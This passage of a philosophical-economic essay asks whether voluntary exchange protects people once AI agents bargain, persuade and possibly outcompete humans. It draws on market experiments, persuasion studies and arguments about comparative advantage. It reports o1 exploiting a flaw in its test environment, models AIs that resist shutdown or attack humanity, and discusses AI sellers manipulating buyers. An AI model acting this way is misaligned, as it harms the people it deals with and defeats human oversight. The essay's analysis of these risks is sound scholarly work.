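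Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, raises a similar problem. If courts refused to enforce contracts that people had signed because they had no acceptable alternative, the very poor would find it much harder to borrow or do business, and so to escape poverty. Olsaretti has suggested a narrower test, which asks whether the other party deliberately and avoidably contributes to the person's being forced. A guide who lets a lost traveller follow him out of the desert passes this test, but one who will help her only if she agrees to work for him for ten years at subsistence wages fails it. Bornschein doubts that even the second guide forces her, since he didn't get her lost. Most people would still see a large difference between the guides, but it is in the terms they offer, so a rule of voluntary exchange that used this test would also need a view about which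 terms are fair.

### When one side has a better agent

If AI agents bargain for people, having a better agent becomes another source of power. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on the company's Claude models traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to negotiate. Each received a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting them.

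The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

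In the mixed markets, people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did worse than people with Opus. A person with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than a person with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical price. One buyer agreed to pay the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it, and $38 when Haiku was. If the seller would have accepted less than $38, both sales were Pareto improvements.

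People with the weaker agent hardly seemed to notice. The researchers asked participants to rate each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. These averages can't rule out unfair deals, because deals that favoured opposite sides would cancel out. But participants also gave little sign of noticing when the researchers showed them their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

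This is a problem for Krier's argument that competition will keep agents loyal, because users won't leave an agent if they can't tell it serves them badly. Users also couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain aggressively. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set themselves.

The sample was small, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending money the company had given them. One asked Claude to make sure people thought of him as nice. Strangers or companies might bargain harder, which could widen the gaps. But Anthropic warns that the price estimates may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus found better opportunities. It notes that Zhu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiating ability in 2025. Imas, Lee and Misra found that year that people's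 instructions do affect how well their agents perform, so the result about aggressive bargaining may not hold elsewhere.

### Could everyone have a good agent?

Supporters of AI bargaining can reply that good agents will soon be cheap enough for everyone. Haiku's users lost money because they were dealing with Opus, a disadvantage nobody had in the all-Opus markets. AI prices have been falling quickly, and selling a bicycle doesn't require the best model. But a company negotiating thousands of salaries has more reason to pay for the best model than any one of its workers does, so the gap between their agents may remain even as both improve.

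A government could close the gap by giving people vouchers for agents as good as those the companies use. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, discusses subsidies of this general kind, along with outright restrictions. It treats the choice of an agent as a game in itself. In one invented example, two parties each choose between a strong and a cheap model, and one of them can also use a tool that looks up market prices. Both choose the cheap model, the party with the tool uses it, and each gets 3.90. Both would have done better with strong models and no tool, getting 3.91 and 4.23.

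Banning the tool in this example raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, with 4.62 going to the first party and 3.85 to the second. But the second party gets 0.05 less than before, so the ban isn't a Pareto improvement unless the first party compensates it. Even a small rule to improve bargaining between agents can therefore fail the Pareto standard that the bargaining was meant to serve.

Agents that bargain equally well also don't give people equally good alternatives. The salaries in the table above already assume that Clara and the company bargain equally well. If the company can get 60 elsewhere, a perfect agent gets Clara 50. To do better, she needs a better alternative. If an unemployment benefit raises her income without the job from 30 to 50, her predicted salary rises to 60, and the benefit costs taxpayers nothing while she works. If the government instead pays her 20 whether or not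 she works, the formula leaves her salary at 50, but her total income is 70. Either payment would also make it easier for her to refuse the job, so if she accepted it, her choice would be more likely to count as voluntary by Olsaretti's definition.

The most optimistic reply appeals to abundance. If, as Drexler expects, AI makes the world so rich that even a tiny share is worth far more than people have today, an unequal split may not matter much. That is a good answer to worries about poverty, but not to objections to the company's power over Clara. The reply also holds only if her share doesn't shrink faster than the total grows. Suppose the surplus from her work rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, but better AI lets the company get 980 without her, up from 60. Nash's solution then gives her 10, half of what she got before. The deal would still be a Pareto improvement, and if she had no better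 offer, even the best agent would probably advise her to accept it.

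## When does saying yes show that a person gains?

Clara's agent can compare her income with the job and without it. An outsider sees only that she accepted, and infers that she expected to gain and probably did. That inference was fairly safe when Ana sold Ben her bicycle. It is less safe when the seller or adviser is an AI that has watched millions of people make similar choices. The buyer may have the facts wrong, or may make a mistake that the seller can predict. The seller may manipulate the buyer, or the deal itself may change what the buyer wants. (Having no decent alternative is a different problem, because the hiker in the desert did gain by buying the water.)

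### A bet that both sides want

Suppose Ana thinks a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and Ben thinks it has a 1/3 chance. An AI broker notices the disagreement and suggests that each put in $1, with Ana taking the $2 if the coin lands heads and Ben taking it if it lands tails. Each thinks they have a 2/3 chance of winning, so each expects to get back 2/3 × $2, or about $1.33, for their dollar. If neither minds risk, both want the bet, so by their own preferences it is a Pareto improvement.

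But they have $2 between them before the bet and $2 after it. If the true chance of heads is p, Ana's average gain is 2p − 1 dollars and Ben's is 1 − 2p. These add up to zero, so no value of p gives both of them an average gain. If the broker charges each of them 10 cents, each still expects to gain 23 cents, although together they lose 20 cents on every bet. An AI agent with the goal of finding Pareto improvements would have a reason to look for people who disagree and keep arranging such bets.

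Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that the same equations can describe a bet or a good trade. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an apple and a banana. Ana likes apples twice as much as bananas, and Ben likes bananas twice as much as apples. If Ana trades her banana for Ben's apple, both are better off, because neither can be wrong about which fruit they like. Economists often treat "a dollar if the coin lands heads" as one more good, like an apple, so that the first welfare theorem covers uncertain outcomes too. The theorem then seems to show that people always benefit from having more things to bet on.

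The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin had already named this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, describes a poor country where an international organisation has offered to build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Everyone in the country wants the bridge. Some expect it to bring a flood of foreign goods and techniques, which they hope will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest expect only a little more trade, and want the bridge because they think their way of life will survive it. Nobody in the example is irrational, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge, because their reasons for wanting it are opposed. He leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

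One repair Mongin considers is to respect unanimous preferences under uncertainty only when people agree about both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes, but he gives an example against it. Suppose 5% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Both draw white. Ana thinks there is a 95% chance that Ben drew black, so she says that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Ben says the same. An observer who hears them both can work out that each drew a white ball, so the total is two, and Ana and Ben are both wrong even though they agree about the probabilities. Mongin notes that they would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers, which suggests that people should pool what they know before they make a deal.

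Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker condition than Mongin's. A change is a "no-betting" Pareto improvement if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief. The coin bet fails, because no single chance of heads lets both sides gain. A deal to share risk can pass. In their example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance but can't afford the risk. Barry thinks it has a 30% chance and puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above 1/6, and Agnes, who no longer risks anything, gains if there is any chance at all. Both would still expect to gain if they agreed on any chance above 1/6, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

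A regulator could use this test without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine requiring pension funds and banks to present a single forecast under which every party to a trade gains. AI agents could attach such a forecast to each deal with little effort.

The test has gaps that a clever AI could use. Suppose an adviser recommends a joint project to Ana and Ben, who have $2 each:

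| What happens | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $3 | $0 |
| Case 2 | $0 | $3 |
| Case 3 | $4 | $4 |

Ana is certain of case 1, Ben is certain of case 2, and both consider case 3 impossible. They therefore agree that the project will turn their combined $4 into $3, yet each wants to invest. The project passes the test because each would expect $2.33 if all three cases were equally likely. Gilboa and colleagues, who give this example, accept that their test requires care about which cases to include. Other economists would allow only forecasts that lie between the parties' own beliefs. This restriction rules out the project, but it requires the regulator to find out what people believe.

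The test can also pass a trade in which only one side is mistaken. If an AI seller knows that a bicycle's frame is cracked and Ben thinks it is sound, the sale passes, because both would gain if the frame were sound. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition may also be too narrow for people who don't reason with definite probabilities.

### Mistakes a seller can predict

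Suppose an AI shop assistant sells Ben a phone. If it asks whether he wants insurance for $8 a month, he says no. If it puts the insurance in his basket and tells him he can remove it, he leaves it there. The assistant has learned that other customers usually do the same, so it puts the insurance in the basket. Ben knows the price, has no false beliefs about phones, and is free to refuse, but whether he accepts depends on how the assistant offers the insurance.

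*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, offers a way to assess Ben's welfare even though his choices conflict. It separates what a person is choosing from the conditions in which they choose, such as the time of day, the default option or the wording. One way to tell them apart is to imagine somebody else choosing for Ben. He would still care about the colour of the phone, but not about what was already in the basket. Bernheim and Rangel then count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If Ben never pays $8 for insurance that he could have for $5, then $5 is better for him. This rule doesn't rank the $8 insurance against no insurance, because he sometimes buys it and sometimes declines it.

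This rule can't produce circles like the stamp collector's. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If she had to choose from all three, A's availability would rule out B, B's would rule out C, and C's would rule out A, leaving her no option. The rule also suits voluntary exchange because it never overrules a choice that a person makes consistently.

Bernheim and Rangel's standard, which relies on what people consistently choose, can't rank the options in exactly the cases where a seller's techniques work. They prove a version of the first welfare theorem, in which a competitive market leaves no alternative that everyone would consistently choose over the result. But the more easily sellers can sway people, the fewer things people choose consistently, and the more outcomes count as efficient. If a seller could talk everybody into anything, every outcome would count as efficient.

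To get more answers, someone has to leave out some of Ben's choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest dropping those made in situations that confuse or manipulate him. That is sensible, but someone has to judge which situations those are. Counting which option Ben chooses most often can't replace that judgement. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a person may understand an option only when someone explains it in one unusual way, and then the rare choice is the better guide. An AI shop can also use the same trick in every sale, which makes the manipulated choice the common one.

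An AI that tries to learn people's preferences from their behaviour has the same difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an AI can't use behaviour alone to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, even if it favours simple explanations. Ben may keep the insurance because he wants it, or because he rarely changes a default. His behaviour also fits the absurd theory that he hates insurance and always does the opposite of what he wants. To rule that theory out, the AI needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their choices.

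### What makes influence wrongful?

An AI can also deliberately cause a false belief or a mistake. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, separates persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation avoids this scrutiny by deceiving them. For example, the shop assistant persuades Ben if it tells him truthfully that one phone in 20 breaks within a year, which he can weigh against the price, but manipulates him if it invents a series of thefts in his street.

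Deception doesn't cover every case, though. The assistant tells Ben nothing false by putting insurance in his basket, or by waiting until he is tired to make the offer. But like lies, these methods would mostly stop working if Ben understood what the assistant was doing and why. A true statistic would still be a reason to buy insurance even if he knew the assistant had picked it to persuade him. So a better account is that influence is wrongful when it works only by bypassing a person's judgement.

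On this account, manipulation is wrong because of the method used, whatever the result. Ben may be glad he bought the insurance if he drops his phone. Manipulation doesn't show that he lost by the deal, but it means his agreement is no longer a reason to think he gained.

### How persuasive AI is

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people on the receiving end. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to raise it, and then rated it again. A typical chat in the first experiment took 14 minutes. All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen ones competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the change in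 agreement, in points, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political:

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. These debaters reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

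The most worrying finding for consent to trades is that participants whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied. False claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Friedman's case for exchange requires people to be reasonably well informed. Each of 37 claims may be a reason that Ben could inspect, but he can't check them all in 15 minutes.

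In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. So AI can change what people do with money as well as what they say. But the sum was small, the researchers had supplied it, and donors weren't buying something for themselves. The result also doesn't show that anyone regretted the gift or was worse off for it.

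The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about opinions but less so about contracts, because someone who signs up for two years of insurance still owes the money after their enthusiasm fades.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a very different result for covert influence, from a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open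 conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to talk about politics.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If any campaign or intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible outside the laboratory, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them.

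These results are good news about politics, but they apply only partly to trade. Covert persuasion was possible only once the subject came up, whereas someone who asks an AI shop about phones has already raised it. A sales conversation is therefore closer to the open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. Many buyers also have no settled view on phone insurance that an AI would need to overcome. But they know that a shop wants to sell them something, and they lose their own money if they are wrong, so they may be more careful than people in a survey. Neither experiment measured whether people accepted deals that were bad for them.

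### A deal that changes what someone wants

In all these cases, Ben has preferences, and the question is whether his choice serves them. A deal can also change the preferences themselves. Suppose Ben subscribes to an AI companion for 20 a month. At first he wants it for the evenings when his friends are busy. After a year he has stopped seeing his friends and prefers it that way. In invented figures, with the fee taken off:

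| | Friends and no companion | Companion and no friends | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By his earlier preferences | 60 | −10 | 70 worse |
| By his later preferences | 10 | 30 | 20 better |

He has agreed to every monthly payment, and nobody has lied to him. Whether he has gained depends on which Ben is the judge.

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed preferences of this kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person unintentionally comes to want less of what is out of reach. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want something else. Sen similarly argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, and so can be satisfied with very little. If Clara stops wanting to translate novels because nobody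 pays for it any more, her checking job will look better by her new preferences, although the job hasn't improved.

When a deal changes what a person wants, neither his earlier nor his later judgment reliably shows whether he gained. The deal hasn't yet influenced his earlier judgment, but relying on that judgment would count against good changes too. A heavy drinker may dread the sober life he will later be thankful for, and a child who hates reading may grow up to love it. Relying on his later judgment is a worse problem when the seller is an AI, because anything that leaves customers content would count as a gain, including a product that made them content by lowering their hopes.

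Requiring both selves to gain amounts to a Pareto test within one life. It would reject the companion, but also the drinker's recovery. It also needs information that choices can't provide. Bernheim and Rangel note that nobody can choose what to have consumed in the past, so no choice shows how a person now ranks the alternatives he had then. In their model of someone tempted by immediate rewards, a version of the test that allows for this ignorance selects the plan the person would have chosen at the beginning. It selects that plan because so little is known about the later selves, so the result doesn't show that the first self is wiser.

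Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once the person's preferences change. They also observe that many designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see online, assume that whatever users are most likely to engage with is what they find most rewarding. A company that trains the companion to keep subscribers makes a similar assumption. The companion can keep Ben subscribed by giving him what he wants or by changing what he wants into something it can easily give, and the record of renewals would be the same in both cases.

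How often AI products do this is still unclear. The effects in Hackenburg's experiments faded, and the covert effect in the eight-week study was tiny, which is some evidence that AI doesn't easily change people permanently. But both results concerned political opinions, and a year with an AI companion involves far more contact and a much more personal subject.

### The critic's dilemma

A critic of *Gaming the Future*, who also doubted that voluntary exchange would protect people from far more capable AIs, argued that these problems create a dilemma. People make systematic mistakes, so their trades with a superintelligent AI needn't leave them better off in the ordinary sense. Someone could try to allow only trades that are good for people, but they would have to systematize common sense about what is good for people and correct it where it contradicts itself or is wrong. Anyone who could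 do that would have solved the main parts of giving an AI the right values, a problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

Supporters can answer that a useful filter needs much less than this. Courts have punished fraud for centuries without a theory of the good life. Applying the no-betting test requires knowing only what people want, not which of them is right, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule relies only on choices. These filters catch some bad deals while leaving most decisions to the people concerned.

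This answer works well for ordinary sellers, who are about as clever as the people who write the rules, but it is much weaker against a very capable AI. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to sell people something they will regret buying, and the law forbids 990 of them. A human salesman may never discover the other ten. An AI that tries millions of conversations and keeps whatever sells will probably find them, even if nobody told it to look for loopholes. So the dilemma gets worse as AI gets better, and a designer who relies on partial filters has to improve them at the same pace.

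### Advisers, warnings and second thoughts

One remedy is to give every buyer a loyal AI adviser of the kind Krier proposes. An AI's persuasive advantage comes from making more claims than a person can handle, so another AI that checks all 37 of them is a natural defence. The adviser could tell Ben that the thefts in his street never happened, or that he usually cancels insurance within a month. This works well against false beliefs and fairly well against predictable mistakes.

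This leaves open what the adviser should do about the companion. If it follows whatever Ben wants at the time, it will help him drop his friends once he wants to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant follow standards for good assistants, negotiated by the people concerned, and not simply its user's preferences. Such standards are possible, since people already expect a good doctor or lawyer to give unwelcome advice, and they are less ambitious than a full theory of human values. But they do contain views about what is good for people, so the critic is partly right. Ben also has to be able to tell whether his adviser is any good, which the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market experiment could not. An adviser persuasive enough to protect him from bad deals could also talk him into them.

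Disclosure is less demanding for everyone. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 UK policy issues, chosen because AI had previously been especially persuasive on them. Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, although a simple label did little. But *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment on conspiracy theories in which a similar warning had no detectable effect, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. The AI became much less persuasive only when researchers told it to argue without evidence.

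The two results may be compatible. A warning gives people a reason to discount what they hear, which may matter less when the AI has strong evidence. If so, warnings would protect buyers mainly from weak arguments, which is their purpose. But people can hardly tell false claims from true ones, so an AI with invented evidence might persuade them despite a warning. A warning could also make Ben distrust an honest adviser.

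A cooling-off period lets buyers change their minds. In the European Union, people have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. This should help when someone buys in a rush of enthusiasm, and the fact that persuasion fades over time supports it. But Hackenburg and colleagues waited more than four months before asking anyone again, so their figures don't show whether 14 days would be enough. The seller must also leave the buyer alone during that period, because an AI that sends Ben a friendly message every morning may keep his enthusiasm going. Waiting could make things worse with the companion, since each day with it makes him more attached.

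Defenders of voluntary exchange can also argue that flawed consent is better than someone else's judgement. An overseer who blocks Ben's purchases may know less about his life than he does, may have interests of its own, and may be open to persuasion too. Its mistakes about insurance would also hurt everyone under its authority, while Ben's mistake loses only him $8 a month. Mongin's point about the bridge supports this defence, since a flaw in people's reasons for saying yes doesn't show that they should have said no.

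This is a strong argument against overruling buyers, but not against limiting sellers. A law could forbid AI sellers to make false claims, or require them to converse at human speed, which cut the AI's effect by about 4 points in Hackenburg's second experiment. Legislators could write such a law without deciding whether Ben should insure his phone. They would still have to decide which sales methods are fair, but that is a smaller question than what is good for people.

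The defence also changes the role of consent. In *Weighing goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome called the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it moves from individuals' preferences to the general good. Broome thought a principle should connect either people's preferences with what ought to happen, or each person's good with the general good. A rule of voluntary exchange can rest on the first connection. The phone and the money are Ben's, so the decision should be his even if he makes it badly. That gives an AI a reason to accept his refusal, but it doesn't entitle the AI's owner to treat his acceptance as proof that he is better off.

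## Would far more capable AIs keep trading with people?

People can refuse an AI only if it asks them for something. The AI shop offers Ben phone insurance because it wants his money and can't simply take it. A far more capable AI might be able to take what it wants, and people might have nothing it wants to buy.

Supporters of trade with AIs usually cite comparative advantage in response to the worry that people would have nothing to sell. Under this principle, which the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

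### Comparative advantage in numbers

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 units of A or 1,000 units of B, and Ana can make 1 unit of A or 2 units of B. The AI gives up 1 unit of A for each unit of B it makes, while Ana gives up only half a unit. She therefore has a comparative advantage in B, even though the AI makes it 500 times faster.

If each B trades for 0.75 A, Ana spends her hour making 2 B and trades them for 1.5 A. Without trade, she could have made only 1 A. The AI gives 1.5 A for the 2 B, and to make them itself it would have had to make 2 fewer A. Each gains 0.5 A, and would still do so if the AI became a thousand times faster at making both goods.

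The AI, though, can make 0.5 A in 1.8 seconds, so it loses by trading if it spends more than that arranging and checking each hour of Ana's work. If it becomes a thousand times faster, the limit drops to 1.8 milliseconds.

The gain also depends on which resource the AI is short of. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. It can copy itself, so it never runs out of time, but it may run out of computer chips. It could then gain by offering people something, perhaps the formula for a new vaccine, in return for maintaining its servers, and using its chips to look for primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so keeping them alive would take few chips away from the AI. But if the AI is short of energy, people use up what it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the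 world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

### A gain that isn't a living

Suppose the land and energy that Ana needs to live cost 3 A for every hour she works, because another AI could use them to make that much. She earns 1.5 A an hour. Bargaining could raise that to 2 A at most, because the AI will make its own B if she asks for more than 1 A per unit. Trade makes her better off, but she still can't buy the land and energy she needs to live.

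Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this point about the whole economy. He uses a standard formula for total output,

Y = T · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output. If AIs can do any job, building more of them increases L, and they can build more factories too, but nobody can build more land. If L and K both grow by a factor g, wages change by a factor of g^−c. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase cuts wages in half unless technology improves. Rents for land rise about 500-fold, so an hour of work pays for a thousandth as much land as before.

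Better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion in this formula, so it doesn't help a worker outbid an AI for a field, though it can reduce how much of the field she needs. Barnett thinks innovation may keep wages rising for many years after AIs can do every job, but he expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. He put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

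That forecast is about wages, and Barnett stresses that people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity. Suppose Ana owns two plots of land, each large enough to live on. She can live on one and rent the other to an AI for 3 A. If AIs bid up the price of land, she gets richer. Her safety then depends on whether AIs respect her ownership.

The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful about wages. He argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people will keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people. A chip shortage would do this, and so would restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. Smith thinks the real economic danger is that AI will leave too little land and energy for people, and he favours laws to limit data centres. So even this optimistic version of comparative advantage relies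 on a rule that trade alone wouldn't produce.

### Work that people want people to do

Some economists give another reason to expect demand for human work to last. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the "relational sector" as a candidate for what will stay scarce. This is work that customers value partly because a person does it, such as teaching a child or performing live music. Salib and Goldstein add that when machines make most goods cheap, people may spend a larger share of their money on whatever still takes human time. Farming and manufacturing, for example, shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century because they became more efficient. *AGI will not make labor worthless* also notes that people have long predicted that machines would make human work worthless, and argues that they probably won't.

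These are good reasons to expect that people will still have things to do, but weaker reasons to expect that they can pay for land. If Ana and Ben cut each other's hair, both may benefit, but together they have no more A than before to bid against an AI for land. Haircuts bring in A only if AIs buy them, or if the customers own something that AIs pay for. Salib and Goldstein mention that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for its own sake, but they call this speculative.

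*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay enough to live on.

### Trading or taking

Comparative advantage explains why an AI can gain more by trading with Ana than by leaving her alone, but an AI that can overpower her can also take her land. If she owns the plot she lives on, the AI gains 0.5 A an hour by trading with her and 3 A an hour by taking the plot, so it gains 2.5 A an hour more by taking the plot.

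In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes the use of Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage to argue that superintelligences would keep trading with people. He writes that the theory assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but it wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them, and many were slaughtered. Europeans could have gained from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they could gain more by taking their land.

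Theft can still be worse for the AI than trade if force is expensive or a court will punish it. Over 10,000 hours, the AI gains 25,000 A more by taking Ana's plot than by trading with her. If a court catches thieves half the time and fines them 60,000 A, the expected fine is 30,000 A, so the AI does better to trade. If the AI is caught only one time in ten, the expected fine falls to 6,000 A and theft is more profitable. Even without a court, trade can be better for the AI if it needs Ana's cooperation for a long time and can't get it by force. Her work would have to be worth more than 3 A an hour to the AI after it had paid her.

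Salib and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to a war between AIs and people over the world's resources. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. But if the AIs' chance of winning is 95%, they can expect 76% from fighting, and people can keep at most 24% in peace. If the AIs would certainly win and the war would destroy nothing, the AIs would do better to take everything than to leave people any share, unless people are useful to them alive. The disagreement point affects any bargain in this way, but here the weaker side may not survive if bargaining fails.

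### Orangutans, ants and sunlight

The critic who posed the dilemma about flawed consent also compared people's future to orangutans' situation today. Voluntary exchange has been very good for humans, but orangutans can't take part in human society, and people have taken much of their forest. Orangutans do some things better than we do, but this hasn't helped them because people don't need their labor. The critic expects people to end up in the same position even if AIs follow the letter of the rules.

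In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, the researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that such comparisons get wrong why people don't trade with ants. People can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, whereas AIs and people can talk to each other. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings and driving off other insects. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for perhaps $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. People can't force ants to do this work, and can at most kill them and take their crumbs.

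Grace is right that being much weaker doesn't by itself make someone useless. But she concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, and that people will then be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. People could still offer to get out of the AIs' way. If ants could understand the offer, people would happily put honey in the garden to get them to leave the kitchen. An AI might likewise pay people to move off land it wanted. That deal would be voluntary, but people have only one planet, so they could run out of places to move.

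Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent AIs wouldn't leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that was surrounding the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth by giving up that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Someone could sell him a cookie for $77 only if he wanted one and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, to keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light.

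Yudkowsky doesn't expect AIs to settle for less than all the light, because companies train them to solve hard problems and he thinks this makes them persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program and get a secret file, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program, which it set to output the file.

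The argument is convincing against anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system. But Earth's sunlight would be such a small gain that an AI could easily be deterred from taking it. If fighting over that light carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, the AI would do better to leave a gap in its solar collectors and let the light through. So the argument applies only to an AI that could use force with almost no risk or effort. An AI that could build collectors all around the Sun might well be able to do that, but much weaker AIs wouldn't.

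### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights concerns these weaker AIs, which are strong enough to have some chance of defeating humanity but not strong enough to be sure of it. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If it turns out to have goals of its own, its owner has every reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to prevent this before it happens. They model the conflict with these payoffs, listing the AIs' first:

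| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. This is the same problem Anil and Bala have with their pesticide, but with much higher stakes.

The obvious remedy is for people to promise not to delete AIs while still making them work. This promise transfers value from people to AIs, and it helps only if AIs get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting and people keep more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving AIs alone. With 5,000 to divide, people can give up 1,500 and keep 3,500. If the total were 3,999, no transfer would meet both conditions. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people would gain by breaking it.

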